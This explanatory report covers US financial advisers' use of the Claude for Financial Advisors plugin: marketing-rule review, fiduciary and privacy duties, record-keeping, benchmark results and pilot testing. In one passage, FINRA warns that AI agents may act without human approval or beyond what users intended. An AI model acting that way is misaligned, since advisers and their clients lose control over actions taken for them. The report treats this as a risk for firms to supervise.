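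The adviser then has to consider whether a trade is suitable, meaning it fits the clients' finances, goals and tolerance for risk. A couple who plan to buy a house in the spring may need cash more than bonds. If one of them is 88 and seriously ill, and the shares have risen tenfold, waiting to sell could spare the heirs a large tax bill. But the couple would have to accept the risk that the shares fall in the meantime. An adviser who knows the family may learn about the illness long before it appears in any system Claude can read.

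## Checking communications, keeping records and staying responsible

Once an adviser has decided what to recommend, Claude can draft the message to the client. It can also draft advertisements of the firm's results, and one of the plugin's skills reviews advertisements.

### What the compliance skill checks

The skill InvestmentNews describes checks marketing materials against the Marketing Rule. InvestmentNews does not describe it as checking whether the advice in a letter suits the client, or whether the letter reveals something private about another family member.

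The Marketing Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020, mainly covers messages that go to more than one person and offer the firm's services to possible clients, or new services to existing ones. The follow-up letter to the Hallorans was about a plan they already had, so it probably wasn't an advertisement under the rule. The law against misleading clients still applied, though, and calling a 71% chance "strong" could have been a problem under it.

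Emails to possible clients are easier to misjudge because a mass mailing can look personal. If Claude writes to 40 local business owners and mentions each one's name and company, the firm should review those emails as advertisements. The SEC said when it adopted the rule that adding a name and some basic details to a mass mailing doesn't turn it into a one-to-one message.

The rule bans untrue statements, important factual claims the firm can't back up, and descriptions of benefits that leave out the risks. It also sets specific conditions for investment returns, testimonials and ratings from outside companies. The compliance officer can decide what the skill should check for by comparing the skill file with the rule and noting anything the file leaves out.

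The file can also fall behind the SEC's guidance. In March 2025 SEC staff relaxed their position on advertisements that show the return on a single investment from a portfolio. A firm can now leave fees out of that figure if it meets several conditions, including showing the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees. A skill based on the earlier guidance would reject some advertisements that the staff now accept.

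### An advertisement with three faults

An invented firm in Columbus, Ohio, wants to put this on its website in November 2026:

> Accounts in our Growth strategy returned 12% in 2025. They averaged 9% a year over the last five calendar years and 8% over the last ten, before fees. All investments can lose money.
>
> We charge less than any other adviser in Columbus.
>
> "They sorted out my pension in a week. I wish I'd called years ago." Denise R., client

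A good review would return something like this:

| Passage | Finding | What the firm needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Returns of 12%, 9% and 8% | The rule requires returns after fees as well, for the same periods and at least as prominent | Get the figures from the performance system, and confirm that they come from real client accounts |
| "Less than any other adviser in Columbus" | The firm must be able to prove this if the SEC asks | Find the evidence or remove the claim |
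| Denise's comment | The draft doesn't show whether she received anything for it | Ask, and disclose any payment next to the comment |

Claude can find the first fault from the text alone. The words "before fees" are honest, but they don't replace the missing figures. For the second fault, Claude can recognise that the claim needs evidence but may be unable to tell whether the firm has any. The third fault is that the firm took $500 off Denise's fee in return for the comment, which doesn't appear in the text. A careless review would pass the comment because the text correctly calls her a client.

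Fees can make a large difference. If the firm charges 1% at the end of each year, the returns fall to 10.9%, 7.9% and 6.9%. Over the ten years, $100,000 would have grown to about $216,000 before the fee and $195,000 after it. Claude shouldn't calculate the published figures by subtracting one percentage point from each return, which would give 11% for 2025 instead of 10.9%. Clients may also pay different fees, and the rule sets conditions for using a standard fee.

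After the firm has answered the questions, the advertisement might read:

> Accounts in our Growth strategy returned 10.9% after fees in 2025 (12% before fees). They averaged 7.9% a year after fees over the last five calendar years (9% before) and 6.9% over the last ten (8% before). All investments can lose money. We charge 1% a year. Denise R., a client, said, "They sorted out my pension in a week. I wish I'd called years ago." We took $500 off her fee for this comment, which gave her a financial reason to praise us.

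Because Denise received no more than $1,000 over twelve months, the firm doesn't need a written agreement with her, but it still has to disclose the payment. In a December 2025 risk alert, SEC examiners flagged missing disclosures on testimonials, endorsements and ratings, according to the guide *AI for Financial Advisors*.

The question about real accounts matters because the strategy might be only six years old. If the ten-year figure came from applying today's mix of funds to old market prices, it would be hypothetical performance, which the SEC has said firms generally can't use in advertisements for a mass audience. In September 2023 the SEC fined nine advisory firms a total of $850,000 for putting hypothetical performance on their websites without the procedures the rule requires.

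A firm can test the skill on this invented advertisement before using it on a real one. If Claude doesn't ask whether Denise was paid, the firm can add that question to the skill file.

### Duties that software can't take over

An adviser's fiduciary duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC divided it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes reasonably inquiring into the client's circumstances before giving advice. An adviser who sold $140,000 of shares because Claude couldn't see an outside bond account would have to explain why nobody asked the couple about other accounts.

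The duty of loyalty requires the firm to disclose its conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to understand and consent to them. Schwab's $4,800 credit towards Claude can create such a conflict, because a firm that accepted it received a benefit from a custodian it may recommend to clients. The firm should check whether its Form ADV brochure, the plain-English document it gives clients, already covers benefits like this.

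The SEC's compliance rule requires firms to write policies designed to prevent violations, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer to administer them. Many firms haven't yet extended their policies to AI. A 2026 survey by ACA Group, the Investment Adviser Association and Yuter Compliance Consulting found that 85% of responding RIAs called AI their top compliance topic, but only 48% of firms had formal policies for human oversight of its output (Almazora, 2026, *Archive Intel ties compliance archive to Claude, other AI assistants*).

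Regulation S-P covers the privacy and security of client data. The SEC amended it in May 2024. Advisers managing $1.5 billion or more had to comply by 3 December 2025, and smaller ones by 3 June 2026. A firm now needs a written plan for responding to data breaches. If someone gains access to sensitive client information, the firm generally has to tell the people affected within 30 days of learning of the breach, unless it investigates and finds that serious harm is unlikely.

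The amendments also require firms to oversee service providers, meaning companies that receive or can access client information while working for the firm. The firm's procedures must be designed to ensure that a provider reports a breach of its systems within 72 hours. Anthropic very likely counts as a service provider because client records pass through its systems when Claude reads them, even though Peter Nolan of Anthropic called Claude "just an orchestrator" on top of advisers' existing systems, as Almazora reported.

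These SEC rules apply mainly to firms registered with the SEC. Most advisers managing less than $100 million register with their state instead, which would include many of the smaller firms that use Schwab. State-registered advisers also owe a fiduciary duty, but they need to check their state's rules on advertising and records. For client data, they generally come under the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule instead of Regulation S-P.

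### What regulators have said about AI

The SEC has mostly applied its existing rules to AI. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, including AI, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. In its examination priorities for 2026, the SEC said examiners would look at whether firms' claims about AI are accurate and whether firms have adequate procedures for supervising AI.

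The SEC had already punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia had advertised that it used AI and its clients' data to choose investments, although it had never built that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC brought both cases under existing law, including the Marketing Rule.

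A firm that uses Claude could make a smaller version of the same mistake. It may be true to tell clients "We use AI to prepare for your meetings", but it is false to say "Our AI watches your portfolio around the clock" if an assistant runs the drift skill once a quarter.

Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA said in a 2024 notice on generative AI that its rules are technology-neutral, so a broker has to supervise an email the same way whether Claude or an employee drafted it. A qualified supervisor generally has to approve a written message before use if it will reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, and a broker using Claude can easily exceed that number in an afternoon.

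FINRA warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that a task with many steps can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used, and limiting what agents can do. These suggestions are not new rules, but they are a useful checklist for an RIA.

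### Is a prompt a record?

The SEC requires advisers to keep copies of their advertisements and of certain written communications, including those about advice they have given or propose to give. They must usually keep these for five years from the end of the financial year. The rule clearly covers a letter that Claude drafted and the adviser sent, if it contains advice. It doesn't mention prompts, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it covers them.

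On the narrow reading, a prompt is an instruction to a piece of software, much like a formula in a spreadsheet. The rule covers communications that the adviser sends or receives, and a draft that stays inside the firm hasn't been sent. Firms don't normally keep every sentence an employee types and deletes in Word.

The case for the broad reading is that the adviser sends the prompt to another company and receives a reply. A reply such as "consider selling $140,000 of shares" concerns advice the firm proposes to give. The SEC's cases over employees who discussed business by text message also covered messages between colleagues, so a communication doesn't have to leave the firm to count. Techvera, a technology supplier, takes the broad view and tells firms to include audit trails of AI activity in the records they already keep. *AI for Financial Advisors* likewise recommends logging prompts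 and outputs, though neither source is a legal authority.

The duty to keep prompts and outputs is clearer in some cases. Advisers must keep the working papers behind the returns they advertise, so if Claude calculated one of the Columbus firm's figures, the prompt and output could well be part of those papers. Almazora also reports that the SEC and FINRA treat AI-generated notes of client meetings like any other client communication that a firm must review and retain. The case for keeping prompts and outputs is generally stronger for brokers, because their record-keeping rule expressly includes internal communications about the business.

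For now, it is safer to keep the prompt and output whenever they lead to a client letter, a recommendation, an advertisement or a CRM entry. Keeping everything else has drawbacks, because a thief could steal more from a larger archive, an opposing lawyer could request more, and somebody has to supervise it. The firm should ask its lawyer about keeping routine prompts and write down the answer, so that employees don't each decide for themselves.

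### Keeping the records and signing them off

A firm could start with this division of work:

| Item | What to keep | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Client letter | The prompt, Claude's draft and the version sent | The adviser |
| Recommendation to trade | The data and its dates, Claude's analysis and the adviser's reasons | The adviser |
| Advertisement | Each published version, the evidence for its claims and details of any payments | The compliance officer |
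| CRM entry | The prompt, the final entry and the name of the person who checked it | The adviser |
| Change to a skill | The old and new files, and the results of any tests | The compliance officer |

Claude's review shouldn't count as approval. In a small firm where the owner is also the compliance officer, a colleague or an outside consultant can read the owner's advertisements.

The compliance officer can then check whether advisers are reading Claude's drafts before approving them. Each month, the officer might pick 20 client letters and compare the drafts with the versions that went out. If an adviser changed nothing in any of them, the drafts may have been excellent, or the adviser may have stopped reading them. Asking that adviser where two of the figures came from should help show which.

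A separate archive matters because Claude may not store records for as long as the law requires. If a firm on the Enterprise plan sets Claude to delete conversations after 90 days, it has to copy the required records elsewhere before then. Archive Intel, a compliance software company, sells a connection that does this automatically. It collects chats, files and Cowork sessions from Claude Enterprise, checks them for possible breaches of SEC and FINRA rules, and passes any concerns to a person. The company charges for each employee monitored.

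The connection doesn't work with the Team plan. A firm on that plan can instead save the prompt, draft and final letter in the client's folder, which takes a minute or so but depends on everyone remembering. That may be manageable with three users, but with fifteen, the risk of missing records is a stronger reason to choose Enterprise than most of its other features.

Archive Intel also sells a connector that lets authorised staff search the firm's archived emails and texts through Claude. It costs $1,200 a year per firm, but is free for customers whose contracts are worth at least $12,000 a year. A compliance officer could ask for every message in which an adviser promised a particular return. The company says that each answer cites the original messages and that Claude can't alter the archive. The officer should still open the cited messages, and an empty result doesn't prove that no adviser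 made such a promise.

### Overseeing Anthropic and the other suppliers

Before connecting client records, the firm should read its contract with Anthropic and write down what data Anthropic receives, how long Anthropic keeps it, which other companies can see it and how soon Anthropic would report a breach. If the contract doesn't promise notice of a breach within 72 hours, the firm should ask Anthropic about this and keep the reply. A ten-person RIA probably can't negotiate special terms, but it can decide not to connect its most sensitive records.

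Each connector may add another supplier to check. If Claude combines notes from Zocks with balances from Orion, three companies have handled the information in the resulting draft. A simple diagram of where the data goes will save time after a breach, when the firm has 30 days to work out which clients to notify.

The firm also needs to watch for legal trouble at its suppliers. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the company's exposure to liability for what AI agents do. The inquiry belongs in the firm's supplier file, along with a date for checking what happened. An RIA doesn't need to stop using Claude because of it, since an inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing.

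The firm should repeat its review at least once a year, and sooner if Anthropic changes its data terms or adds a feature that gives Claude more access. It also needs a way to work without Claude, because an adviser who can't prepare for a meeting when Claude is down for a morning depends on it too much.

### What to tell clients

No SEC rule requires a special notice each time an adviser uses AI, but a firm may still have to disclose that use if it is important to the advice or creates a conflict of interest. A firm probably doesn't have to disclose that it formats agendas with Claude. If it uses Claude to choose which clients should sell their shares, it may well have to describe this in its brochure.

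Under Regulation S-P, a firm generally doesn't have to let clients opt out before it shares their data with a company that works for it. The firm should check that its privacy notice and contracts fit this arrangement. Recording a meeting is subject to separate rules, and some states require everyone in the conversation to consent.

Even where the law doesn't demand it, a short explanation gives clients a chance to ask questions. For example:

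> We use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to prepare for meetings and draft letters. It can read your account and planning records. One of our advisers reviews its work before we use it, and we make all recommendations ourselves.

The firm has to make sure this stays true. If advisers begin approving letters without reading them, the third sentence will be false for every client who received it. The firm should also decide what to do if a client objects. It may be able to keep that client's records out of Claude by restricting permissions in Orion and the CRM, but it should test this before promising it.

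### Advisers in the United Kingdom

Anthropic launched the product for US advisers, Professional Adviser reported. A UK firm can use Claude's general features, but it shouldn't rely on a compliance skill written for the SEC's Marketing Rule. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, and its detailed rules differ from the SEC's. For example, UK rules have generally allowed a firm to show past performance before charges if it discloses their effect, but the skill would reject an advertisement that did this.

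The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas of the business. UK data protection law also applies. Firms normally have 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm that sends client records to Anthropic in the United States also needs a lawful basis for the transfer.

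## Testing accuracy and time saved

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a study of Claude for Financial Advisors in the twelve weeks since its launch, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have released error rates or timings. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks of Claude's models, a few advisers' experiments with client portfolios, and studies of AI in other kinds of office work. This is useful background, but a firm has to test its own meeting briefs to find out how often they will be wrong.

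### How Claude scores on financial research

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called Finance Agent, which covers the work of a junior analyst who studies public companies. In one sample question from *Finance Agent v1.1*, the model has to work out how Netflix's share buybacks changed between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024. It must find the right two annual reports, add up three months of purchases in each, and calculate the change, a fall of 79%.

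In October 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the benchmark with 55.3%. By May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.4% on a revised version. Vals AI then wrote a harder test with 927 questions, and Opus 4.7 scored 51.5% on it. In October 2026 Vals AI replaced that test too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 58.1% on the 927-question test and 67.3% on its replacement, version 2.1. Comparing the 55.3% with a current score is a poor way to judge how much Claude has improved.

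These are the scores for several current models on 25 November 2026, from Vals AI's *Vals Index*:

| Model | Company filings (Finance Agent v2.1) | Building financial models in Excel | US corporate tax research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.8% | 75.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.3% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 68.6% | 76.5% | 54.9% |
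| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 60.7% | 76.0% | 24.3% |

Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model on company filings, but Sonnet 5.5 came within about two points of it and did better on tax. These results suggest that a firm shouldn't assume Anthropic's most capable model is its best at everything. The tax questions concern companies, so the scores don't measure how well Claude would handle a couple's Roth conversion.

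Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* divides each answer into weighted checks and marks some of them as dealbreakers, so the percentages aren't simply the share of questions a model got right. A model that fails a dealbreaker gets no credit for the question, while one that misses a smaller point loses part of the credit. The best score was 65.4% with partial credit, but 55.8% when an answer had to pass every check. Results also varied a great deal by type of work. The top score was 84.8% on earnings analysis and 34.5% on financial modelling.

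Another Vals AI test, Financial Coaching Bench, is closer to an adviser's work because it involves households. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* describes how each model coached a simulated client through 256 situations, such as a letter from a debt collector or a first checking account. Vals AI scored the conversations against a checklist that practitioners wrote. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.2%, and the top twelve models were within 2.4 points of each other.

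For about 95% of the failed items on that checklist, the model had left out the advice or given only part of it. If Claude's meeting briefs have the same weakness, an adviser who checks only what is written will miss most of the problems. The benchmark's clients had simpler finances than most households that pay an adviser, though, and a skill file lists what Claude should cover, which may reduce omissions.

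### Why a benchmark score isn't an error rate for briefs

Vals AI chose difficult questions, many of which depend on footnotes or several documents. Much of the work in a meeting brief is easier, such as copying a balance or summarising a note, so Fable's score of 69.5% doesn't mean that 30% of an adviser's briefs will be wrong.

In other ways the brief is harder. Companies publish their filings in a fairly standard form, and each benchmark question has one correct answer. A firm's own records may be out of date or cover two people with the same name, so Claude can copy them correctly and still produce a misleading brief. The benchmark also doesn't cover information that Claude can't reach, such as the outside bond account that changed the result of the drift review.

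The tools also differ. Vals AI gives every model the same six tools, including a calculator and a search of company filings, and allows up to two hours per question. The plugin uses a firm's connectors and Anthropic's skill files, and either could make the same model more or less accurate.

A brief also contains many statements, so small error rates add up. Suppose a brief has 30 statements and Claude gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 26% of briefs will contain at least one error. At 99.9% accuracy, about 3% will. These percentages don't measure how serious the errors are.

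### An adviser's test with four account statements

Allan Roth, founder of the advisory firm Wealth Logic, tried Claude on a real portfolio and described the results in Advisor Perspectives' *Analyzing the Analysis* (2026). He gave Claude four statements from February 2026, about 20 pages, and asked it to summarise the portfolio and recommend changes. The portfolio had a target of 68% in shares, with two thirds of those in US companies, and $80,000 of new cash to invest. Roth used the Pro plan but didn't say which Claude model he used, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

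Claude correctly identified that the portfolio had uninvested cash, was well diversified and cheap, and held too little in shares. Its arithmetic was much worse. It reported a total of $1,369,280 across five accounts but left more than $200,000 of taxable investments out of its breakdown, and tables that should have had the same total had different ones. If the reported total was right, the omission came to about 15% of the portfolio.

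Some of the recommendations were also wrong. Claude suggested selling a US Treasury bond because it yielded only 0.125%, overlooking that the owner had bought it at a discount. A bond that costs $95 and repays $100 a year later earns more than 5%, even if it pays almost no interest. Claude also recommended selling an inflation-protected bond fund because it wrongly concluded that the portfolio had too much in bonds.

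When Roth asked Claude why it hadn't checked its sums, it offered to write and run a short program to do them. This corrected much of the arithmetic and improved the recommendations, though Roth still thought a person had to review them. A firm can use its skill files to tell Claude to calculate every total with code and to stop if two tables don't match. That would probably have exposed the missing $200,000, but not the mistake about the bond.

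Tyler Grube, a financial consultant in Toronto, also found calculation errors in his experiments with Claude, according to ThinkAdvisor's *AI Can't Do Math So How Does It Do With Portfolio Allocations* (2026). Jon Ulin, a Florida adviser who uses ChatGPT and other AI tools, finds them good at spotting overlapping investments but weaker at precise arithmetic, checking cost basis and judging what suits a client.

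Roth tested one portfolio, using PDF statements rather than connectors, and Anthropic has released several new models since, so his test is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to look for than to how common they are now. He had also helped design the portfolio, which made the errors easier to spot. The financial planner Mike Piper told him that someone who didn't already know the subject would find them very hard to catch.

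### Studies of AI advice and time saved

Taha Choukhmane of MIT's business school and other researchers asked 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and sent these to two OpenAI models and one from Google. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers from age 22 to 89. The advice moved people closer to what standard economic models recommend, but it tended to let portfolios shift with the market instead of rebalancing them. The AI models also gave better advice to people who knew more about finance or had used AI before.

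The researchers didn't test Claude, and their simulated clients had no human adviser. But two advisers at a firm who word their requests differently could still get advice of different quality about the same household. Having every adviser use the same tested skill should reduce that difference.

There is less evidence on time saved. No controlled study seems to have timed advisers preparing for meetings with and without AI. Kitces's figure of an hour per meeting is for advisers without an AI notetaker, so it doesn't measure how much time Claude saves.

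The closest large experiment, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), studied general office work by more than 7,000 people at 66 companies. The researchers, several of whom worked for Microsoft, randomly chose who got the company's Copilot assistant in their email, meeting and writing programs. In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers didn't detect a change in how much work people did or what kind. Writing an adviser's follow-up letters is similar to this office work, but combining a client's records from five systems is not.

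People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may not apply today. Still, a firm should time the work instead of asking its advisers how much time they think they saved.

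Saving time doesn't necessarily make a firm more money. Kitces Research found in 2025 that advisers whose programs worked well together were happier with their technology, but didn't earn more revenue per adviser or per employee. Revenue was much more strongly associated with having support staff and higher-paying clients. The research compared firms and wasn't an experiment, so it can't rule out a revenue benefit from better-connected software.

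### A pilot with past meetings

A firm can start with 60 past meetings for which it still has the brief an employee wrote. The sample should include some difficult households, such as a divorced couple, a family with a trust, and a parent and child with the same name. If the firm tests only simple cases, it will learn little about how Claude handles the clients where mistakes are most likely.

Before seeing Claude's brief, the adviser who led each meeting lists about ten things it should contain. For the Hallorans, the list would include Tom's new retirement date and the projection that didn't reflect it. The firm can then count omissions as well as false statements.

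If the firm tests Claude in December on a past meeting, such as the Hallorans' November review, Claude may find the notes from that meeting and use them to "predict" that the Hallorans would discuss the roof. The tester should therefore turn the connectors off and give Claude copies of the records as they stood the day before the meeting. This tests the skill's instructions but not the connectors, so the firm should also try the full plugin on some upcoming meetings before relying on it.

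Before anyone reads the results, the firm should agree on how to grade mistakes. For example:

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could lead to bad advice, cost the client money or reveal something private | Tells the Hallorans about their granddaughter's college fund |
| Moderate | Would embarrass the adviser or make a colleague redo work | Leaves out an unanswered question from the last meeting |
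| Minor | Needs correcting but wouldn't affect the client | Puts investment performance first when the firm wants it last |

The grader should check where each figure came from, even when it is correct, because a stale balance may match the current one this time and be $60,000 out next time. Similarly, BigFinanceBench (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a set of 928 financial research tasks written by experts, gives marks for the individual steps behind an answer, including the choice of source and time period, because an analyst needs to be able to audit how the answer was produced.

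The grader should check the employee's brief the same way, since people also copy the wrong number and forget promises. Ideally, someone puts both briefs into the same template and removes the names, so the grader doesn't know which one Claude wrote. If Claude's 60 briefs contain 12 moderate errors and the employees' contain 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the totals are 40 and 10, the firm has found a real problem and can look for a pattern, such as most errors involving tasks in the CRM.

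Claude can help with part of the checking. In another Vals AI test, language models had to decide whether an extract from a company filing supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it, and they were right at least 99.2% of the time. This suggests that a separate run of Claude could compare each statement in a brief with the record it came from. But Vals AI gave the models the right extract and made the false claims by editing the original text. In a firm's records, the extract might be out of date, and this check can't find a promise the brief leaves out.

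The firm also needs to know how many mistakes its advisers catch. A tester can add one serious error to each of ten briefs and give them to advisers who have agreed to take part but don't know which briefs have been changed. If they miss two of the ten, the firm can't rely on their checks to catch every serious error. The tester needs to remove the altered briefs afterwards so that nobody uses them in a meeting.

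### What 60 briefs without a serious error would mean

Finding no serious errors in Claude's 60 pilot briefs would be encouraging, but the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 60 briefs would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%.

If a test finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases tested, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

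| Briefs tested, with no serious errors | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors in 200 briefs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 30 |
| 60 | 5% | 10 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |

The true rate could be much lower, even close to zero. If the firm finds one serious error in the 60 briefs, the highest plausible rate rises to about 8%.

These rates are for unchecked drafts. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and advisers catch four out of five of them, 1% of briefs will still have one when the meeting starts, or two in 200 client meetings.

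The rule also assumes that the test briefs resemble the ones the firm will produce later. Testing briefs for sixty retired couples with two accounts each doesn't show how Claude will handle a business owner with three trusts. The error rate can also change with a new Claude model, an edited skill or a different CRM. The firm should keep about 20 of the test meetings and rerun them after each change, which is enough to reveal a large new problem but not a small one.

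### Working out the time saved

To measure time saved, the firm can time the preparation for upcoming meetings. Past meetings aren't suitable because the adviser already knows what happened. The firm can toss a coin to decide whether Claude or an employee prepares each meeting, since advisers may otherwise give Claude the easy households and conclude that it is fast. The time should include finding facts in programs that Claude can't reach, checking the draft and correcting it. If the adviser answers emails while Claude works, the wait doesn't count.

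If an adviser has 200 meetings a year and spends 60 minutes preparing for each, and Claude reduces that to 10 minutes of preparation and 20 minutes of checking, the adviser saves 30 minutes per meeting, or 100 hours a year. If setting up the plugin and training people takes 30 hours, the saving in the first year is 70 hours.

The result depends heavily on the checking:

| Minutes of checking per meeting | Minutes saved per meeting | Hours saved over 200 meetings | First-year result after 30 hours of setup |
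|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 100 | 70 hours saved |
| 30 | 20 | 67 | 37 hours saved |
| 41 | 9 | 30 | No gain or loss |
| 45 | 5 | 17 | 13 hours lost |

If checking takes 45 minutes per meeting, the adviser would need 360 meetings, nearly two years' worth, to recover the setup time. If it takes 20 minutes, 60 meetings would be enough. In either case, the net time saved should be better in the second year because most of the setup is finished, although somebody still has to maintain the skills.

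Several advisers at a firm can share one setup. If six advisers each have 200 meetings and the setup still takes 30 hours in total, the firm would save a net 70 hours in its first year even with 45 minutes of checking per meeting. Each adviser would also need some training, which would reduce the gain.

The pilot also takes time. If writing the list of facts and grading both briefs takes 40 minutes per meeting, 60 meetings take 40 hours, which would cut a single adviser's first-year saving from 70 hours to 30. A very small firm might reasonably test only 20 briefs and accept knowing less about rare errors, provided it keeps checking every brief carefully.

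It also matters whose time the firm saves. Suppose an assistant who costs $40 an hour used to spend an hour preparing the brief, and the adviser's time is worth $150 an hour. The old brief cost $40. With Claude, ten minutes of the assistant's time and 20 minutes of the adviser's cost about $57, before any subscription fee. The brief takes half the time but costs about $17 more. If the adviser already spent ten minutes reading the assistant's brief, the old cost was $65, and Claude saves about $8 per meeting before the fee.

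## What the launch changes for advisers, software suppliers and clients

Anthropic and its partners predict that the product will help advisers serve more people, as well as save them half an hour on a meeting brief. A firm can check the time saved by timing its own briefs. If advisers do more of their work in Claude, some of their software suppliers could also lose business. Twelve weeks after the launch, these wider effects are still mostly predictions.

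### How advisers have reacted

Shirl Penney, whose company Dynasty Financial Partners is one of Anthropic's partners, told the festival audience that the launch was "as big [a] moment as I have seen in my career". Charlie Rocco, chief executive of Moneco Advisors, was in the audience and isn't on the published list of partners. He told Rogers that being able to query and update all of a firm's systems in ordinary language would be a "game changer", and that he expected the tool to help advisers rather than replace them. He was speaking on the day of the launch, so this was a forecast rather than a report of using the plugin. Updating those systems also depends on connectors that can change data, and few suppliers have confirmed that theirs can.

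A week later, Salinger asked whether the tool was "revolutionary" or "just another integration". Claude can combine several programs to answer a request that no supplier planned for, whereas an ordinary integration moves particular data between two programs. There is still a good case for calling it just another integration, because advisers' programs already exchange data and notetakers already prepare meeting material and file notes. An adviser who only runs the meeting brief may hardly notice the difference.

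Not every partner was as confident as Penney. Michael Camp of 55ip told Rogers in October that "all of us are trying to figure out what the impact will be". Two executives at advisory firms, Andrew Altfest and Brian Green, had been cooler still about Anthropic's May templates. They told InvestmentNews that building pitch decks and screening client files was the easy part. (Altfest also founded FP Alpha, which sells AI planning software.)

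### How many firms use it

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the number of advisory firms that have installed the plugin. The nearly 17,000 RIAs that use Schwab are only potential customers. Schwab must know how many firms claimed its $4,800 credit by 30 November. That number would be a useful early figure, but it would count new Enterprise subscriptions, including those of firms that bought Claude to write emails and never connected a client record.

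The best evidence on use comes from before the launch. *NewEdge advisors reshape client work with AI in weeks after Anthropic rollout* (Randall, 2026) describes rapid uptake at NewEdge Capital Group, led by the advisers. They used Anthropic's tools for tasks such as translating annuity contracts into plain English and preparing webinars. Claude can do both without a link to a portfolio platform or CRM, so NewEdge's experience suggests that advisers like Claude but not that they need the September connectors.

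Advisers still used AI mostly for administrative tasks such as meeting notes, according to a survey by Vanguard and the research firm Escalent that Williams (2026) reported three days after the launch in *Advisors want more client time. Is AI actually giving it to them?* If a later survey finds many more advisers using it for portfolio or tax reviews, that would be a sign of real change, though other AI products could also have caused it.

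### Whether there are too few advisers

Anthropic argues that a shrinking profession could serve more people if software took over some of the work. The evidence that the profession is shrinking is mixed. Cerulli Associates, a research company, has estimated that more than a third of US advisers plan to retire within ten years, but the number of advisers won't fall if enough new ones replace them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 326,000 jobs for personal financial advisers in 2024 and projected growth of about 10% by 2034.

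The consulting firm McKinsey was more pessimistic in 2025, forecasting that the number of advisers would fall by about 0.2% a year and that the country would be short of roughly 100,000 by 2034. On a base of 300,000, that decline would remove only about 6,000 advisers in a decade, so nearly all of the shortage comes from McKinsey's forecast that more people will want advice. It's safer to say that demand may grow faster than the number of advisers than to say that the profession is shrinking.

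More than four in ten workers don't know whom to turn to for advice, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI) survey that Anthropic cites. That could mean there are too few advisers, or that people can't tell which ones are suitable, affordable or honest. Dee Dee Chadwick of the insurer Nationwide took the second view at an EBRI webinar in June, saying people "just don't know how to navigate the advice landscape". Financial Planning's *The planning prospects who are 'hidden in plain sight'* gives 2026 survey results that fit this view. Workers were more likely to get financial information from family and friends (39%) or their own online research (35%) than from an adviser (33%).

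AARP, the organisation for older Americans, surveyed people over 50 who had never used a professional to plan their retirement. The most common reason they gave was that they preferred to handle it themselves (41%). Others said they had little saved (35%), didn't think they could afford it (30%) or didn't know whether they could trust a professional (20%). Faster meeting preparation might eventually make advice more affordable, but it doesn't address the other three reasons.

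Even on cost, the effect may be small. Suppose a household has $50,000 invested and pays its adviser 1% a year. That $500 fee covers about three hours and twenty minutes of the adviser's time at $150 an hour. Two one-hour meetings a year, each with an hour of preparation and an hour of follow-up, take six hours. If Claude saves half an hour of preparation per meeting, the total falls to five hours, and the firm still loses money on the client.

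The effect on the whole country would also be modest. If 300,000 advisers each saved 100 hours a year and a new client took 20 hours, each adviser could add five households, or 1.5 million in total. That is just over 1% of the roughly 130 million US households. It would matter a great deal to those families, but most people in the EBRI survey would still have no adviser.

### Suppliers that Anthropic now competes with

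Henry-Moreland and Kitces describe much of the AI software sold to advisers, including Hazel, Slant and Jump, as an "advisor-friendly layer" over a model from Anthropic or OpenAI. They argue in InvestmentNews that the plugin seems designed to make the separate interface and the flat monthly fee unnecessary. Anthropic would then sell directly to advisers who now reach its model through one of its customers.

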